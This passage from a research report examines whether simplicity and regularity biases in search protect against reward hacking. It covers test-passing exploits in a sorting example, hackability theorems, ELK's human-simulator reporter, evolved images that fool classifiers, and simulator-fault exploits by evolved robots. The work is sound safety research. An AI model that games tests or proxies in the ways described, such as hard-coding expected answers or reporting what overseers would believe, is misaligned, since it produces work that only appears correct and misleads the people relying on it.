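A search for a sorting routine might produce a program that returns an empty list, one that looks up memorised answers, or one that sorts. Suppose the first takes 20 bits and the third 60, and each test uses a list of six different numbers in random order. Six numbers can be ordered in 720 ways, so each memorised answer takes log₂720, or about 9.5 bits, rounded up here to 10. The code that returns the stored answers one after another takes another 20 bits, so the look-up program takes 20 + 10n bits for n tests.

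Memorising answers is a familiar hack. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) reproduces a policy for AI agents that prohibits returning hard-coded expected values. Under the policy, any approach that would fail on unseen inputs counts as reward hacking.

Let the proxy reward be the fraction of tests passed, and set β to 100, which is enough to rule out a program that fails every test. (With β below about 28, the empty list would outweigh the real sort even while scoring nothing.)

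| Tests | Empty list | Look-up table | Real sort | Heaviest program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lists, checking only that the output is in order | 20 bits | 120 bits | 60 bits | Empty list, by 2⁴⁰ |
| 3 lists, comparing the output with the right answer | Fails | 50 bits | 60 bits | Look-up table, by 1,024 |
| 5 lists, comparing the output with the right answer | Fails | 70 bits | 60 bits | Real sort, by 1,024 |
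| 10 lists, comparing the output with the right answer | Fails | 120 bits | 60 bits | Real sort, by 2⁶⁰ |

Adding tests makes the look-up table longer, and with more than four lists it is longer than the real sort. The crude exploit, which returns an empty list, takes 20 bits however many lists there are. A simplicity bias therefore protects against memorising but not against the crude exploit, which can only be removed by changing what the tests check.

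A partial repair may replace one exploit with another. Suppose the programmer also checks that the output is as long as the input. The empty list now fails, but a program that returns the right number of zeros passes. If that program takes 30 bits, it is about a billion times heavier than the real sort. Or suppose the programmer compares only one of the ten outputs with the right answer and leaves the other nine tests unchanged. The real sort now scores 1.0 and the empty list 0.9, but at β = 100 the empty list is still about 50 million times heavier. Raising β above 277 makes the real sort outweigh the empty list. But a hybrid program that returns one memorised answer and nine empty lists also scores 1.0 and takes only about 35 bits, so it outweighs the real sort at any β.

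The look-up table is long only because it has to contain the answers. If the test software keeps the answers in a file that the program can read, a short program can copy them, and its length doesn't grow with the number of tests. Adding tests then wouldn't help, and the programmer would have to block access to the file. Dharna and colleagues make a similar distinction, saying that a flawed reward generally needs a new reward, while a loosely constrained environment usually needs bug fixes or enforced constraints. Blocking the file is a hard restriction, because no program, however short, can then copy the answers.

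### Why the hackability theorem favours hard restrictions

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies, two non-constant rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies in the same order. In their cleaning robot example, the proxy that leaves out only the kitchen is unhackable if every policy cleans a fixed set of rooms, but it becomes hackable if policies can be random. A policy that always cleans only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. A policy that cleans all three rooms with probability 0.4, and otherwise cleans nothing, earns 0.8 on average and is worth 1.2. Switching from the random policy to the attic policy therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

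The proof works in the same way for policies that can make a random choice at the start and stick to it. Suppose two rewards, neither of them constant, never rank two policies in opposite orders. They must share a best policy and a worst policy. A mixture can play the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both rewards rise steadily from their lowest value to their highest, so any other policy matches the mixture at some λ on the proxy reward and at some λ on the true reward. If these two values differed, a mixture with λ between them would beat the policy on one reward and lose to it on the other, which contradicts the assumption. The two values must therefore be equal for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order. In the example, cleaning only the attic matches the mixture at λ = 1/2 on the proxy and at λ = 1/3 on the true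 reward, so the mixture with λ = 0.4 is worse than cleaning only the attic on the proxy and better on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues use a different proof for policies that choose at random afresh at every step, but reach the same result for any set of these policies that has "volume". Roughly, a set has volume if it contains some policy and every small adjustment to that policy's action probabilities. The set of all policies within a small margin of the best proxy reward has volume, and so does the set of all nearly deterministic policies. Ruling out low scorers, or policies that behave very randomly, therefore doesn't avoid the result.

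The result is more encouraging for a finite set of policies, which has no volume. For any true reward, there is a non-constant proxy that ranks the policies differently and is still unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement. The theorem represents each policy as a point, given by how often the policy takes each action in each state, and these points must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a non-constant reward can only rise or fall, so two such rewards rank the policies either identically or in opposite order. The corrected theorem shows only that some unhackable proxy exists. Other proxies can still be hackable, such as the one that rewards only the attic, even though the robot has just eight sets of rooms to choose from.

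The same paper studies faults in the simulator instead of the reward, where one policy does better than another in the simulator but worse in the real world. A counterexample shows that the conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy do not guarantee a comparable simulator. Theory therefore gives less assurance that a restricted encoding protects against bad physics, such as the faults that let the four-legged robot slide or shoot forward, than against a badly chosen reward.

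None of this supports a soft bias, because the factor 2^(−K) is never zero, so every policy stays in the set. Some generative encodings, by contrast, may be restrictive enough to escape the theorem. If six numbers determine thousands of action probabilities, the policies the encoding can express have zero volume in the space of all policies. Skalse and colleagues largely leave open which infinite sets of this kind allow an unhackable proxy, and give one example that does and one that does not.

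A soft bias can still make hacking rarer, a possibility the theorem does not address. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and suggest that future work account for how likely a search is to encounter each policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a reasonable proxy is hackable only if its best policy is worse than a reference policy under the true reward. A soft method might meet a standard like this if it changes which policy training produces. The link that Ackermann and colleagues derive between flat optima and reward accuracy also offers this kind of probabilistic help.

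Skalse and colleagues worry that simple behaviours with a low proxy reward and a high true reward may turn up early in training and lead people to trust the proxy. Further optimisation would then raise the proxy reward and lower the true one. A search with a simplicity bias is especially likely to follow this course if the exploit is complex but earns a higher proxy reward.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice requires limiting the set of policies or controlling the optimisation. In the weighting model, controlling the optimisation means keeping β small. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) analyses the effect of this when a system picks one of n responses using a reward model with normally distributed errors. If the system always picks the top scorer, the average error of the chosen response grows without limit as n increases. With a softened choice, the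 average error settles at a finite value. The weighting model gives the same value, β times the variance of the errors, so halving β halves the average error but doesn't remove it.

### Do exploits need more detail than intended solutions?

The best argument for protection is that an exploit needs extra detail about the particular situation it has to work in. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) considers an agent that tricks a learned reward model with specially crafted inputs. It notes that the agent may not be able to choose these inputs freely, and would have to find actions that make its surroundings produce the right sequence of observations. If that takes a long and exact plan, the exploit resembles the 80-bit solutions in the second case above.

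The forum post *Bias towards simple functions; application to alignment?* applies the argument to everyday requests. A digital assistant asked for a story could copy one from the internet or kidnap an author and force them to write one. The post's author expects a neural network to favour copying because its instructions are much shorter, but admits that the claim is hard to make precise. If the description language includes the phrase "tell me a story", the same four words describe both plans. A commenter adds that an agent that does a task can be simple to build even when its behaviour would be complicated to explain. The post's author replies that a short description of such an agent is itself a short program for the task. That is correct, but it weakens the case for protection, because a system that can already plan may need only a short instruction to arrive at an intricate exploit.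 It can work out the details as it goes, much as the program with access to the answer file didn't need to store the answers.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) works through the argument and a reply to it in more detail. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer. The reporter could pass this training in the intended way, by translating what the predictor has worked out into human terms. It could also pass by working out what a person watching the video would believe. This "human simulator" is an exploit because it gives the wrong answer once a thief tampers with the camera convincingly enough.

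A penalty on complexity looks promising here because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world and draw conclusions from what they see, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's terms to human ones. Training a separate reporter for each narrow type of question would make the dictionary even shorter.

But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor gets more complicated, while the human simulator stays the same length. If a predictor represents the world as solid objects, the dictionary might need only a short rule to count the people in a room. That rule is longer for a predictor that works with molecules, and longer still for one that works with atoms or fields. Suppose the simulator takes 1,000 bits. If the dictionary takes 900 bits, the penalty favours the translator by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. It favours the simulator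 by the same factor if a larger predictor needs a dictionary of 1,100 bits.

Christiano and colleagues concede that the physics example is not very realistic, but they think translation may already be complex for existing neural networks. They look for any plausible situation in which a training strategy fails, so the counterexample does not indicate how often a complexity penalty would fail in practice. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for solutions to the same problem, also describes it as especially hard when direct translation can be very complex. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising computation time, because the translator could reuse work that the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to compute what a person would believe. They could not rule out that a suitable set of training questions would make the translator reliably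 faster.

The reply applies beyond the diamond, because people usually write a proxy reward by leaving things out. Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3, but the proxy gives one point per room. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom earns 2 points and is worth 2.5 to the owner, while cleaning only the kitchen earns 1 point and is worth 3. If the robot has time for only one of these plans, it needs information about the kitchen's value to choose the better one, and the proxy does not reward it for storing that information. Leaving out detail does not always make a proxy hackable. Skalse and colleagues show that this one would be unhackable if the kitchen were worth 2.

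Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found a similar problem in a system that tries to learn what a person wants from what the person does. The system looks for a reward function and a planner (a procedure that turns the reward into behaviour) that together reproduce everything the person does. One such pair has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that ignores it and outputs the observed behaviour. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and has a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward. Both pairs are barely longer than a description of the behaviour itself, and no pair can be much shorter than that. A sensible pair also has to separate the person's mistakes from their preferences, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue makes it longer. Even if a designer ruled out pairs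 like the first two, simplicity could not settle whether the person wants something or its opposite, because reversing both the reward and the planner reproduces the same behaviour at almost no extra length.

This result is about inferring rewards, so it does not measure how often training ends in an exploit. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe their simplicity results as semi-formal, because they depend on a "reasonable" description language and nobody has settled what counts as one. If the sensible pair were the shortest way to generate the behaviour, a bias towards short descriptions would favour it.

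## Experiments that compare direct and generative encodings

To test how a bias towards regularity affects reward hacking, an experimenter could run the same evolutionary search on one task, once with a direct encoding and once with a generative one, and count the exploits. Comparisons of evolved controllers have mostly measured something else. Clune and colleagues tested which encoding scores higher and did not count exploits. Their results are still relevant because they show how much an encoding can change which solutions evolution finds, and this is the only way an encoding can affect reward hacking.

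### Tasks with adjustable regularity

Clune and colleagues built tasks whose regularity they could adjust. *Evolving Artificial Neural Networks with Generative Encodings Inspired by Developmental Biology* (Clune, 2010) describes the experiments, including the earliest ones from 2008. The generative encoding was HyperNEAT, which uses a CPPN to set a network's connection weights. The main direct encoding, FT-NEAT, evolves a network of the same size but stores every weight separately. Both follow NEAT's rules for crossover and for maintaining diversity, so most of the difference between them comes from the encoding, although a CPPN can gain nodes as it evolves and an FT-NEAT genome cannot.

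In the simplest task, called Target Weights, evolution has to reproduce a hidden list of 81 connection weights. A chosen share of the weights have the same value, and the others are each set randomly. HyperNEAT did better when more weights were equal, and after 100 generations it was ahead of FT-NEAT on every version with at least 60% equal weights. FT-NEAT did equally well however many weights were equal. It started more slowly, but by generation 1,000 it had overtaken HyperNEAT on every version with 80% or fewer equal weights.

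The version with 90% equal weights shows why. HyperNEAT found the common value within a few generations, then made almost no progress on the other 10% for hundreds more. Clune notes that HyperNEAT should in theory be able to make any exception, but often fails to in practice. The soft bias therefore worked much like a hard restriction during the experiment. HyperNEAT would probably have just as much trouble finding an exploit that needs a single odd shin, like the one in the earlier example, or an intended solution that needs one odd part.

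The second task, Bit Mirroring, uses a 7 × 7 grid of inputs, each set at random to 1 or −1, and a grid of outputs of the same size. Each input has a partner output that should match its value, so the network has to keep one connection from each input and turn off the other 48. The task is most regular when each partner sits directly opposite its input. HyperNEAT solved that version perfectly in all but two trials. As Clune moved more partners to random columns, HyperNEAT's score fell quickly, and once half or fewer were still in the same column as their inputs, it got no measurable benefit from those that were. The same happened when partners were moved to random rows.

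HyperNEAT usually beat FT-NEAT even when the partners were scattered, presumably because every input still needs the same pattern of one connection on and the rest off. FT-NEAT overtook it only when Clune shrank the grid, which made the pattern repeat fewer times. Clune remarks that it was hard to invent problems irregular enough to favour the direct encoding.

| Task | What made it less regular | HyperNEAT clearly ahead | HyperNEAT behind |
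|---|---|---|---|
| Target Weights, after 1,000 generations | Fewer equal weights | All weights equal | 80% or fewer equal |
| Bit Mirroring, 7 × 7 grid | Partners in random columns, then random rows | All versions but one | None |
| Bit Mirroring, random partners | Smaller grids | Larger grids | Small grids |
| Four-legged robot | More faulty joints | 0 or 1 faulty joints | 8 or 12 faulty joints |

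### Running and falling over

The last row of the table comes from a simulated robot with three joints in each leg. Evolution set as many as 800 connection weights in its controller. Fitness rose steeply with the greatest distance the robot reached from its starting point in six seconds. To make the task less regular, Clune gave some joints a fixed error of up to 2.5 degrees, so the same command moved different legs differently. He ran each encoding 50 times at each number of faulty joints, and added ordinary NEAT, which can also grow the controller's network, as a second direct encoding. HyperNEAT did significantly worse than FT-NEAT with eight faulty joints and significantly worse than NEAT with twelve.

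On the version without faults, all 50 of HyperNEAT's best robots had regular gaits. Most either bounded with all four legs together or galloped with three legs together and the fourth in opposite phase. A few of the directly encoded robots also ran well, but most flailed, tripped or cartwheeled until they fell. HyperNEAT's controllers were also more regular. A standard compression program saved an average of 4,488 bytes on a file of HyperNEAT's weights and 3,349 bytes on a file of FT-NEAT's.

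Clune then removed the six-second limit and timed how long the best robots kept going. Only HyperNEAT's gaits lasted longer than six seconds on average. This is the closest these experiments come to comparing a proxy reward with a true objective. A trial ended when any part of the robot except a lower leg touched the ground, but the robot kept credit for the distance it had covered, so a wild lunge that ended in a fall could still earn a good score. If the designer wanted a robot that runs, such a lunge is a mild exploit, and the generative encoding produced fewer falls. But an exploit has to score well, and the directly encoded robots generally scored worse, so most of their falls look more like poor attempts at running than exploits.

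Clune ended any trial in which the joints changed direction more than 960 times, because constant vibration would break real motors. That rule would block the regular shaking-legs exploit from the earlier example, so the results also cannot show whether HyperNEAT would have found it more often than a direct encoding.

HyperNEAT's offspring also differed more from their parents. Among offspring produced by mutation alone, Clune found that 5.8% of HyperNEAT's were more than 20 times as fit as their parent, against 0.35% for FT-NEAT and 0.21% for NEAT. Many of these gains may only have been recoveries from an earlier, very harmful mutation. Still, a mutation that alters every leg at once can reach a distant solution in one step, whether that solution is a good gait or an exploit.

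Which patterns are regular for HyperNEAT depends on where the experimenter places the neurons. When Clune scattered the controller's inputs and outputs at random positions, HyperNEAT did worse than with a sensible layout, though it still beat FT-NEAT. The order in which he placed the legs also affected what kind of gait evolved. A designer could in principle choose a layout that makes an exploit irregular, but would have to know about the exploit in advance.

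### A hybrid that adds exceptions

Clune and colleagues fixed HyperNEAT's weakness with a method called HybrID, which runs HyperNEAT for part of the search, copies the resulting connection weights into direct genomes, and continues the search with FT-NEAT. On the four-legged robot, they made the switch after 500 of the 1,000 generations.

| Faulty joints | HybrID's gain over HyperNEAT |
|---|---|
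| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 27% |
| 8 | 64% |
| 12 | 44% |

HybrID's gains were statistically significant with four or more faulty joints, and it also beat both direct encodings on every version. Clune compared the controllers before and after the switch to direct encoding and found that the direct phase never made a major change to the overall pattern. In many runs, it noticeably altered only a few connections.

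If HyperNEAT protects against irregular exploits, HybrID gives up some of that protection. A controller that runs well may differ by only a few irregular connections from one that exploits a fault in the simulator, and the direct phase is good at adding them. Clune did not look for such exploits, but his results suggest that designers will often want to relax a bias towards regularity, because the exceptions it blocks are frequently useful.

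### Learning rules that carry over to new tests

A solution can score perfectly on a few tests and fail all the others, like the look-up table that memorises sorted lists. Tonelli and Mouret (2013), in *On the Relationships between Generative Encodings, Regularity, and Learning Abilities*, asked whether regular networks do better on tests that evolution never used. Like Clune, they did not count exploits, but their measure comes close to counting those that rely on memorising the tests.

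Tonelli and Mouret used a simulated Skinner box, a cage in which an animal learns which lever to press. The network receives one of four lights as input and chooses one of four levers, then gets a reward or a punishment. Its connections change with experience, so evolution has to produce a network that can learn. Any lever can be the right answer for any light, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possible sets of associations. The fitness function used between one and seven of these sets. After each run, they tested the best network on all 256.

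The experiments compared a direct encoding with a simplified version of HyperNEAT and a map-based encoding. The map-based encoding is a hard restriction because it describes groups of identical neurons and must treat every neuron in a group alike. Each combination of encoding and number of training sets was run 30 times, for a total of 630 runs.

The direct encoding needed at least six training sets to produce networks that learned about as generally as those the map-based encoding produced with two. The simplified HyperNEAT fell in between. All the map-based networks and 80% to 100% of the HyperNEAT networks had at least one axis of symmetry. For the direct encoding, the share rose from 20% with one training set to 60–70% with six or seven. Across the experiment, networks with more symmetries tended to learn more of the 256 sets.

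A stronger bias toward regularity thus reduced the number of tests needed for evolution to select a general solution. The task suits this bias, though, because the intended solution is regular, with the same learning rule working for every light and lever.

Regularity was neither necessary nor sufficient for general learning. One directly encoded network with little symmetry scored 0.99 out of 1 on the full set, while a regular HyperNEAT network evolved on a single set scored 0.70. Tonelli and Mouret explain that symmetries don't help if they are in the wrong place.

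They attribute the flexibility of the regular networks to connections that selection never favoured directly. Evolution copied a useful structure to places where the training sets did not need it, and the copies helped with new sets. Clune saw something similar in the four-legged robot, whose controller had spare outputs that moved nothing. HyperNEAT generally wired those outputs in the same pattern as the rest of the network, whereas FT-NEAT's wiring of them looked random. Spreading a tested pattern into untested places helps if the pattern is part of the intended solution, but the encoding will presumably spread an exploit in the same way.

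### Images evolved to win a classifier's confidence

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) comes closest to a direct test. It evolved images to raise a trained classifier's confidence that they belonged to a class such as "starfish". This confidence was the proxy reward. The researchers had hoped for recognisable pictures, so an unrecognisable picture that received high confidence was an exploit.

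One version of the search used a direct encoding with separate numbers for each pixel, or 196,608 numbers for a 256 × 256 colour image. The other used a CPPN that started small and grew. There was good reason to expect recognisable pictures from the CPPN, because visitors to Picbreeder, a website where people breed images by picking the ones they like, had already used CPPNs to make pictures that both humans and the classifier could identify. The encoding could therefore represent intended solutions, and evolution had found some when people selected the images.

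Nguyen and colleagues attacked the classifiers LeNet, which was trained to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and AlexNet, which was trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For each class, the search kept the image that had received the classifier's highest confidence so far. It mutated images from this collection to find better ones.

| Classifier's training data | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence | Typical image |
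|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Direct | 200 | 99.99% | Static |
| MNIST | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% | Strokes and bars |
| ImageNet | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% | Static |
| ImageNet | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% | Repeating patterns |

Almost none of the images would be recognisable to a person who did not know the class. The encoding made no difference to how well the exploits scored on MNIST, but on ImageNet the CPPN was far better at finding them, using a quarter as many generations. This counts against the idea that a bias towards regularity protects against reward hacking, at least when the reward is the confidence of a classifier like these.

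The direct encoding's low figure on ImageNet seems to reflect the difficulty of tuning nearly 200,000 independent numbers by random mutation, not a scarcity of irregular exploits. Evolution with that encoding still passed 99% confidence for 45 classes. Nguyen and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, which changes all the pixels together in whatever direction raises the confidence, and it reached 99.99% with images that were also mostly unrecognisable. The directly encoded search found fewer exploits because it was worse at raising the reward, and it didn't produce good pictures of the target objects, such as starfish, either.

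The encoding did change the kind of exploit. The CPPN images often contained a feature that sets the class apart, such as the orange of a starfish against blue water, red stitching on white for a baseball or a grid of buttons for a remote control. Such a pattern has a much shorter description than a convincing photograph, and the weighting model predicts that a simplicity bias does harm in this case.

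Repetition also raised the score. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated parts from the CPPN images by hand, the classifier's confidence dropped a little in many cases. They take this as a sign that the classifier had learned local features more than the overall arrangement of an object. Extra rows of buttons should make an image look less like a remote control, but they raised the classifier's confidence. Repetition is also what a CPPN produces most easily, so the encoding happened to favor images that exploited this flaw in the proxy.

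Exploits are not always easy to distinguish from intended solutions in this experiment. Some of the CPPN images resemble their class once a viewer knows what it is, and a selective art competition accepted a set of them for display. Nguyen and colleagues did not report what share of the images people could identify under each encoding, so the comparison relies on confidence scores and the researchers' own view of the pictures rather than a measured exploit rate.

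When Nguyen and colleagues added regularisation, a soft bias, to gradient ascent, the images became more recognisable, as intended, and the classifier's confidence in them fell slightly. In earlier work this regularisation was a penalty on large pixel values, so it favours small pixel values rather than the regularity of a CPPN. This suggests that a soft bias can help when it favours something that real photographs have and the exploits lack.

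Nguyen and colleagues favor the explanation that a classifier has to divide up the space of all possible images, including those unlike its training data. The region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part that contains real photographs, and an image deep inside that region gets high confidence. This fits the view that faults are so common that nearly any encoding can reach one. Cats and dogs were the hardest classes to fool. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the classifier had seen more pictures of them, or that an image had to score high for one breed and low for many similar ones. In either case, exploits were harder to find where the proxy was better.

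### Transfer between classifiers, and retraining

An exploit may depend on quirks of one classifier or on something many classifiers share. To find out, Nguyen and colleagues evolved CPPN images against one network and tested them on another that differed only in its random starting weights. On ImageNet, the second network gave 64.4% of the images the same label as the first, although only 6.1% received at least 99% confidence from both. On MNIST, the figures were 46.0% and 27.3%. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures, about a fifth of the images kept their label, far more than expected by chance with 1,000 classes.

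Fooling several networks at once was harder than fooling one, but still possible. After 4,000 generations of evolution, the average confidence of three networks with different architectures was above 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes. All these tests used CPPN images, so they do not show whether regular exploits transfer better than irregular ones.

Nguyen and colleagues then tried to remove the exploits by retraining. They gave the ImageNet classifier an extra class for fooling images, filled it with 9,000 images that had fooled the original network, and trained a new network on the enlarged set. Against the new network, the CPPN search reached a median confidence of 11.7%, down from 88.1%. The same approach failed on MNIST. After 15 rounds of evolving new fooling images and retraining, evolution still produced unrecognisable digits with 99.99% confidence, although fooling images by then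 made up a quarter of the training data. They suspect that a network can tell CPPN images from photographs more easily than from handwritten digits.

The ImageNet result suggests that regular exploits can share features that a defender can learn to detect. That would be an advantage of a generative encoding even if the encoding does not make exploits rarer. But these features seem to come from the encoding more than from the exploits. The retrained network put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures in the class for fooling images, though it had never seen CPPN pictures like them. A filter of this kind would reject many intended solutions along with the exploits.

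These classifiers are old, so the percentages should not serve as estimates for current networks. AlexNet's architecture dates from 2012, and the top prediction of the version in the experiment was wrong for 42.6% of test photographs. The comparison between encodings probably depends less on the classifier's accuracy, but it used only one network for digits and one for photographs.

### Controllers built from fixed modules

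Researchers often design controllers for robot swarms in simulation and then copy them to real robots, where the controllers tend to perform worse. The difference between simulation and reality is called the reality gap. *Towards an integrated automatic design process for robot swarms* reports the argument that this drop in performance is a form of overfitting, in which a controller adapts to conditions present only during the design process.

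In *AutoMoDe*, Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2014) tried to prevent this with a hard restriction. AutoMoDe assembles each controller from ready-made modules. Some modules are simple behaviours, such as exploring, stopping or moving towards a light. Others are conditions for switching between behaviours, such as the floor being black. The search chooses the modules, connects them and tunes their settings. It cannot create new behaviours, even if the simulator would reward them. AutoMoDe is not biased towards symmetry or repetition, so it tests restriction rather than a generative encoding like a CPPN.

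AutoMoDe is usually compared with EvoStick, a simple method that evolves a neural network. For the small e-puck robot, the network connects 25 inputs directly to the speeds of two wheels, so evolution has 50 weights to set. Chocolate, a later version of AutoMoDe, has six behaviours and six conditions. According to *Automatic modular design of robot swarms using behavior trees*, its controllers may contain up to four behaviours, each with up to four switching conditions. That allows roughly 6²⁰, or 4 × 10¹⁵, selections of modules before any tuning. If each of EvoStick's weights could take only ten values, there would be 10⁵⁰ possible networks.

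*Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) compared Chocolate with EvoStick and eight more elaborate ways of evolving networks. The five missions included gathering on a black patch and making round trips between food and a nest. Each method designed ten controllers per mission, with 200,000 simulation runs for each controller. The researchers then tested the controllers on 20 real e-pucks. The baseline was a random walk, in which robots go straight until they meet an obstacle and then turn by a random amount.

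In simulation, the evolved networks did about as well as Chocolate, and in some cases better. On the real robots, the performance of all the networks dropped sharply. They did significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than the random walk. Chocolate's performance also fell, but by much less. The random walk did about equally well in both settings, which suggests that the simulator was reasonably accurate and that the networks failed because evolution had fitted them to the simulator's errors. All the methods had used simulated noise and random starting positions, the standard precautions against the reality gap.

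Hasselmann and colleagues credit Chocolate's success to its smaller space of possible controllers. That may be only part of the reason, because people wrote the modules and may have left out manoeuvres that work only in simulation. Chocolate also uses a different search algorithm. The evolved networks provide a partial check, since some had a hidden layer of neurons and others, including EvoStick's, had none. If a simpler network were enough for protection, those without a hidden layer should have held up better, but the differences between the networks disappeared on the real robots. The kind of controllers that the modules ruled out seems to have mattered at least as much as the number that remained.

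They also cite earlier results suggesting that early stopping, which ends the search before it has finished raising the simulated score, could help. In the weighting model, this amounts to keeping β small, which would reduce the advantage that a high simulated score gives any exploit, regular or irregular.

### Is overfitting a simulator reward hacking?

These controllers count as exploits by the definition at the start of the report, since they score well in simulation but fail on the real robots that the designer cared about. Under that definition, the swarm experiments are good evidence that a hard restriction protects against reward hacking. *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms* (2023) found that EvoStick did better in simulation and Chocolate did better in reality. This reversal has the same form as Skalse and colleagues' condition for a hackable proxy, with the simulated score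 as the proxy reward and the real score as the true reward.

One could reasonably object that these two failures are different. The robot that shoots across the floor because of a fault in the physics is not walking even inside the simulator, and anyone watching can see the problem. A swarm that makes many round trips to a simulated nest is doing what the designer asked in the only environment it has run in. Its controller may fail in reality because of many small inaccuracies in the simulator, none of which anyone would call a loophole.

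Some of the failures look more like exploits than others. Hasselmann and colleagues noticed that simulated robots slipped past each other and along the walls, while real ones got stuck, probably because the simulator did not model friction well. A controller that raises its score by pushing through a crowd is exploiting that fault. Other failures look more like ordinary fragility. Some controllers moved the whole swarm in neat circles in simulation, but the circles became squashed and irregular on real robots, probably because no two real robots have quite the same sensors and motors. An experimenter could distinguish the two kinds of failure by correcting the friction in the simulator and rerunning the same controllers. Those that depended on the fault should score lower.

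Either way, the evidence concerns flaws in the environment. The designers' scoring rules were mostly sound, because a swarm that really made many round trips would have done its job. Restricting the design to ready-made modules might not prevent a bad rule from being exploited. For instance, if a mission rewarded robots for standing on black floor when the designer wanted them to carry something there, Chocolate could exploit the rule with the modules "explore" and "stop".

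The amount of protection also depends on the robot. The 2023 study repeated the comparison on a second platform, the Mercator. Chocolate again performed satisfactorily in reality, but EvoStick handled the reality gap better than it had on the e-puck, the robot it was designed for. The researchers had not expected this, and they call their results preliminary. The finding suggests that an evolved network does not always need a restriction to transfer to real robots, and that how much performance it loses depends partly on the simulator's errors for that robot.

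## Case reports of exploits found by evolutionary and program search

Experiments that compare encodings rarely count exploits. Case reports describe exploits in detail but almost never include a second run with a different encoding. They can still indicate whether an exploit was simpler than the behaviour the designer wanted, and whether reusing parts made it easier to reach. Most of the cases below come from the collection by Lehman and colleagues that also contains the empty-list routine.

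### Sims's virtual creatures

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks in a physics simulator, along with the networks that drove their joints. He used a generative encoding in which the genotype was a graph. Each node described a kind of block, and the connections between nodes could build a block several times, mirror it or repeat it in a chain. Each node also held the neurons that controlled its block, so copying a block also copied its controller.

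The proxy reward for movement on land was average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but Lehman and colleagues report that the early creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. Some somersaulted to keep moving for longer. Falling was simpler than walking because a rigid tower needs no controller. Evolution could also improve it in small steps. A pole of height h that topples about its foot moves its centre h/2 along the ground, so any mutation that lengthened the pole raised the score. Sims's encoding could stack copies of a block to make a tower, but one long block falls just as well, so a search with a direct encoding would probably have found the same exploit.

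Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle on the ground before scoring began. Later creatures crawled, hopped and moved like inchworms. Many were still very simple, including some that rocked themselves forward by wagging one appendage in the air, but they moved under their own power. The fix did not produce another exploit, as it should have if simplicity bias only ever replaced one exploit with another.

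In simulated water, some creatures reached impossible speeds by quickly twitching small body parts. The simulator calculated motion in time steps, and during fast movements its errors accumulated and gave the creature energy it had not produced. Twitching takes less coordination than paddling, and the encoding could multiply a useful twitch by copying the body part together with its neurons. This exploit is the closest real case to the shaking legs in the four-legged robot example, although Lehman and colleagues do not say how many parts twitched.

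The jumping exploit needed more detail. If a creature struck the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, a fault in the collision code threw it into the air. A creature with many moving parts hits itself often, so the search could have found the right contact by chance and then only had to preserve it. The exploit otherwise seems similar to the odd-shin fault, which depends on one exact contact.

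### Krčah's jumpers

*Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008) applied the main components of the NEAT algorithm to whole robots, so the search started with small designs.

In one set of experiments, the proxy reward for jumping was the greatest height that the creature's centre of gravity reached. Evolution usually produced a creature about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that scored well without moving. Krčah then changed the reward to the greatest height reached by the block that started lowest, so a motionless tower scored nothing. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times as high as before. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up into the air as the body turned over.

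Here the repair led to another exploit, slightly more complex than the first. The tower needed no movement and the pole needed one kick, while a real jump needs a mechanism that pushes the whole body upwards. Neither exploit depended on repeated parts. Strong selection could also explain the pole. Its score was nearly ten times higher, so selection would have kept it even if it had been fairly intricate, provided that the search found it.

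Evolved creatures are not always as simple as they could be. Mutation in Krčah's system could shrink a body part but never delete it. One swimmer had a small "fin" on its back, the remains of a large block that a mutation had added early in its evolution. When the block began to get in the way, mutations shrank it to the minimum size and moved it to where it did the least harm.

### Soft robots with only a few cells

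Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, evolved soft robots made of cubes called voxels in a 10 × 10 × 10 grid. Some voxels swelled and shrank rhythmically like muscle, and others were passive. A CPPN received each voxel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returned whether the voxel existed and what it was made of. Fitness was the distance the robot moved in ten cycles of swelling and shrinking.

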